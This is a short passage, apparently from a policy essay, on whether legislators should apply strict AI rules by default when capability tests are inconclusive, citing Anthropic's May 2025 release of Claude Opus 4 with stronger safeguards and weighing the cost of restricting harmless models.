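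Legislators could reduce these problems by applying the strict rules by default, including when tests are inconclusive, unless the developer showed that its model lacked the capability. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached its threshold for help with weapons. This approach catches more of the dangerous models, but it also restricts harmless ones whenever the tests are poor. That may be acceptable for a requirement to guard a model against theft, but with a ban on training it would bring back most of the dispute that the trigger was supposed to avoid.
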